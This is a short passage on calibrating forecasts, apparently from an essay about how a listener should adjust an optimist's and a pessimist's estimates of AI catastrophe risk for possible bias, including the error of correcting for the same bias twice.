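The direction of the optimist's bias is fairly clear, because his wish to survive and his stake in his work would both make his estimate too low. A listener who knows nothing about his reasons could fairly raise it from 2% to about 3%. That adds one percentage point but raises the estimated risk by half, which matters to anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

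A listener doesn't know which way to adjust the pessimist's estimate, because no study has measured how much a career in AI safety raises an estimate, and the studies of dread found effects in both directions. The listener might reasonably leave her figure at 40% and treat it as somewhat less precise, anywhere from about 30% to 50%. Cutting it to 5% because she works in AI safety would assume that bias had multiplied her odds by almost 13, far more than the experiments have found. Raising the optimist's figure to 20% because he owns shares would assume that bias had divided his odds by about 12.

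The listener should also avoid correcting for the same bias twice. Suppose she reads the optimist's case, decides that it relies too much on AI assistants blocking attacks, and settles on 6% herself. If his wishes made him overrate that argument, she has already corrected for them by giving it less weight. Raising her estimate further because he works for an AI company would correct for his wishes a second time.
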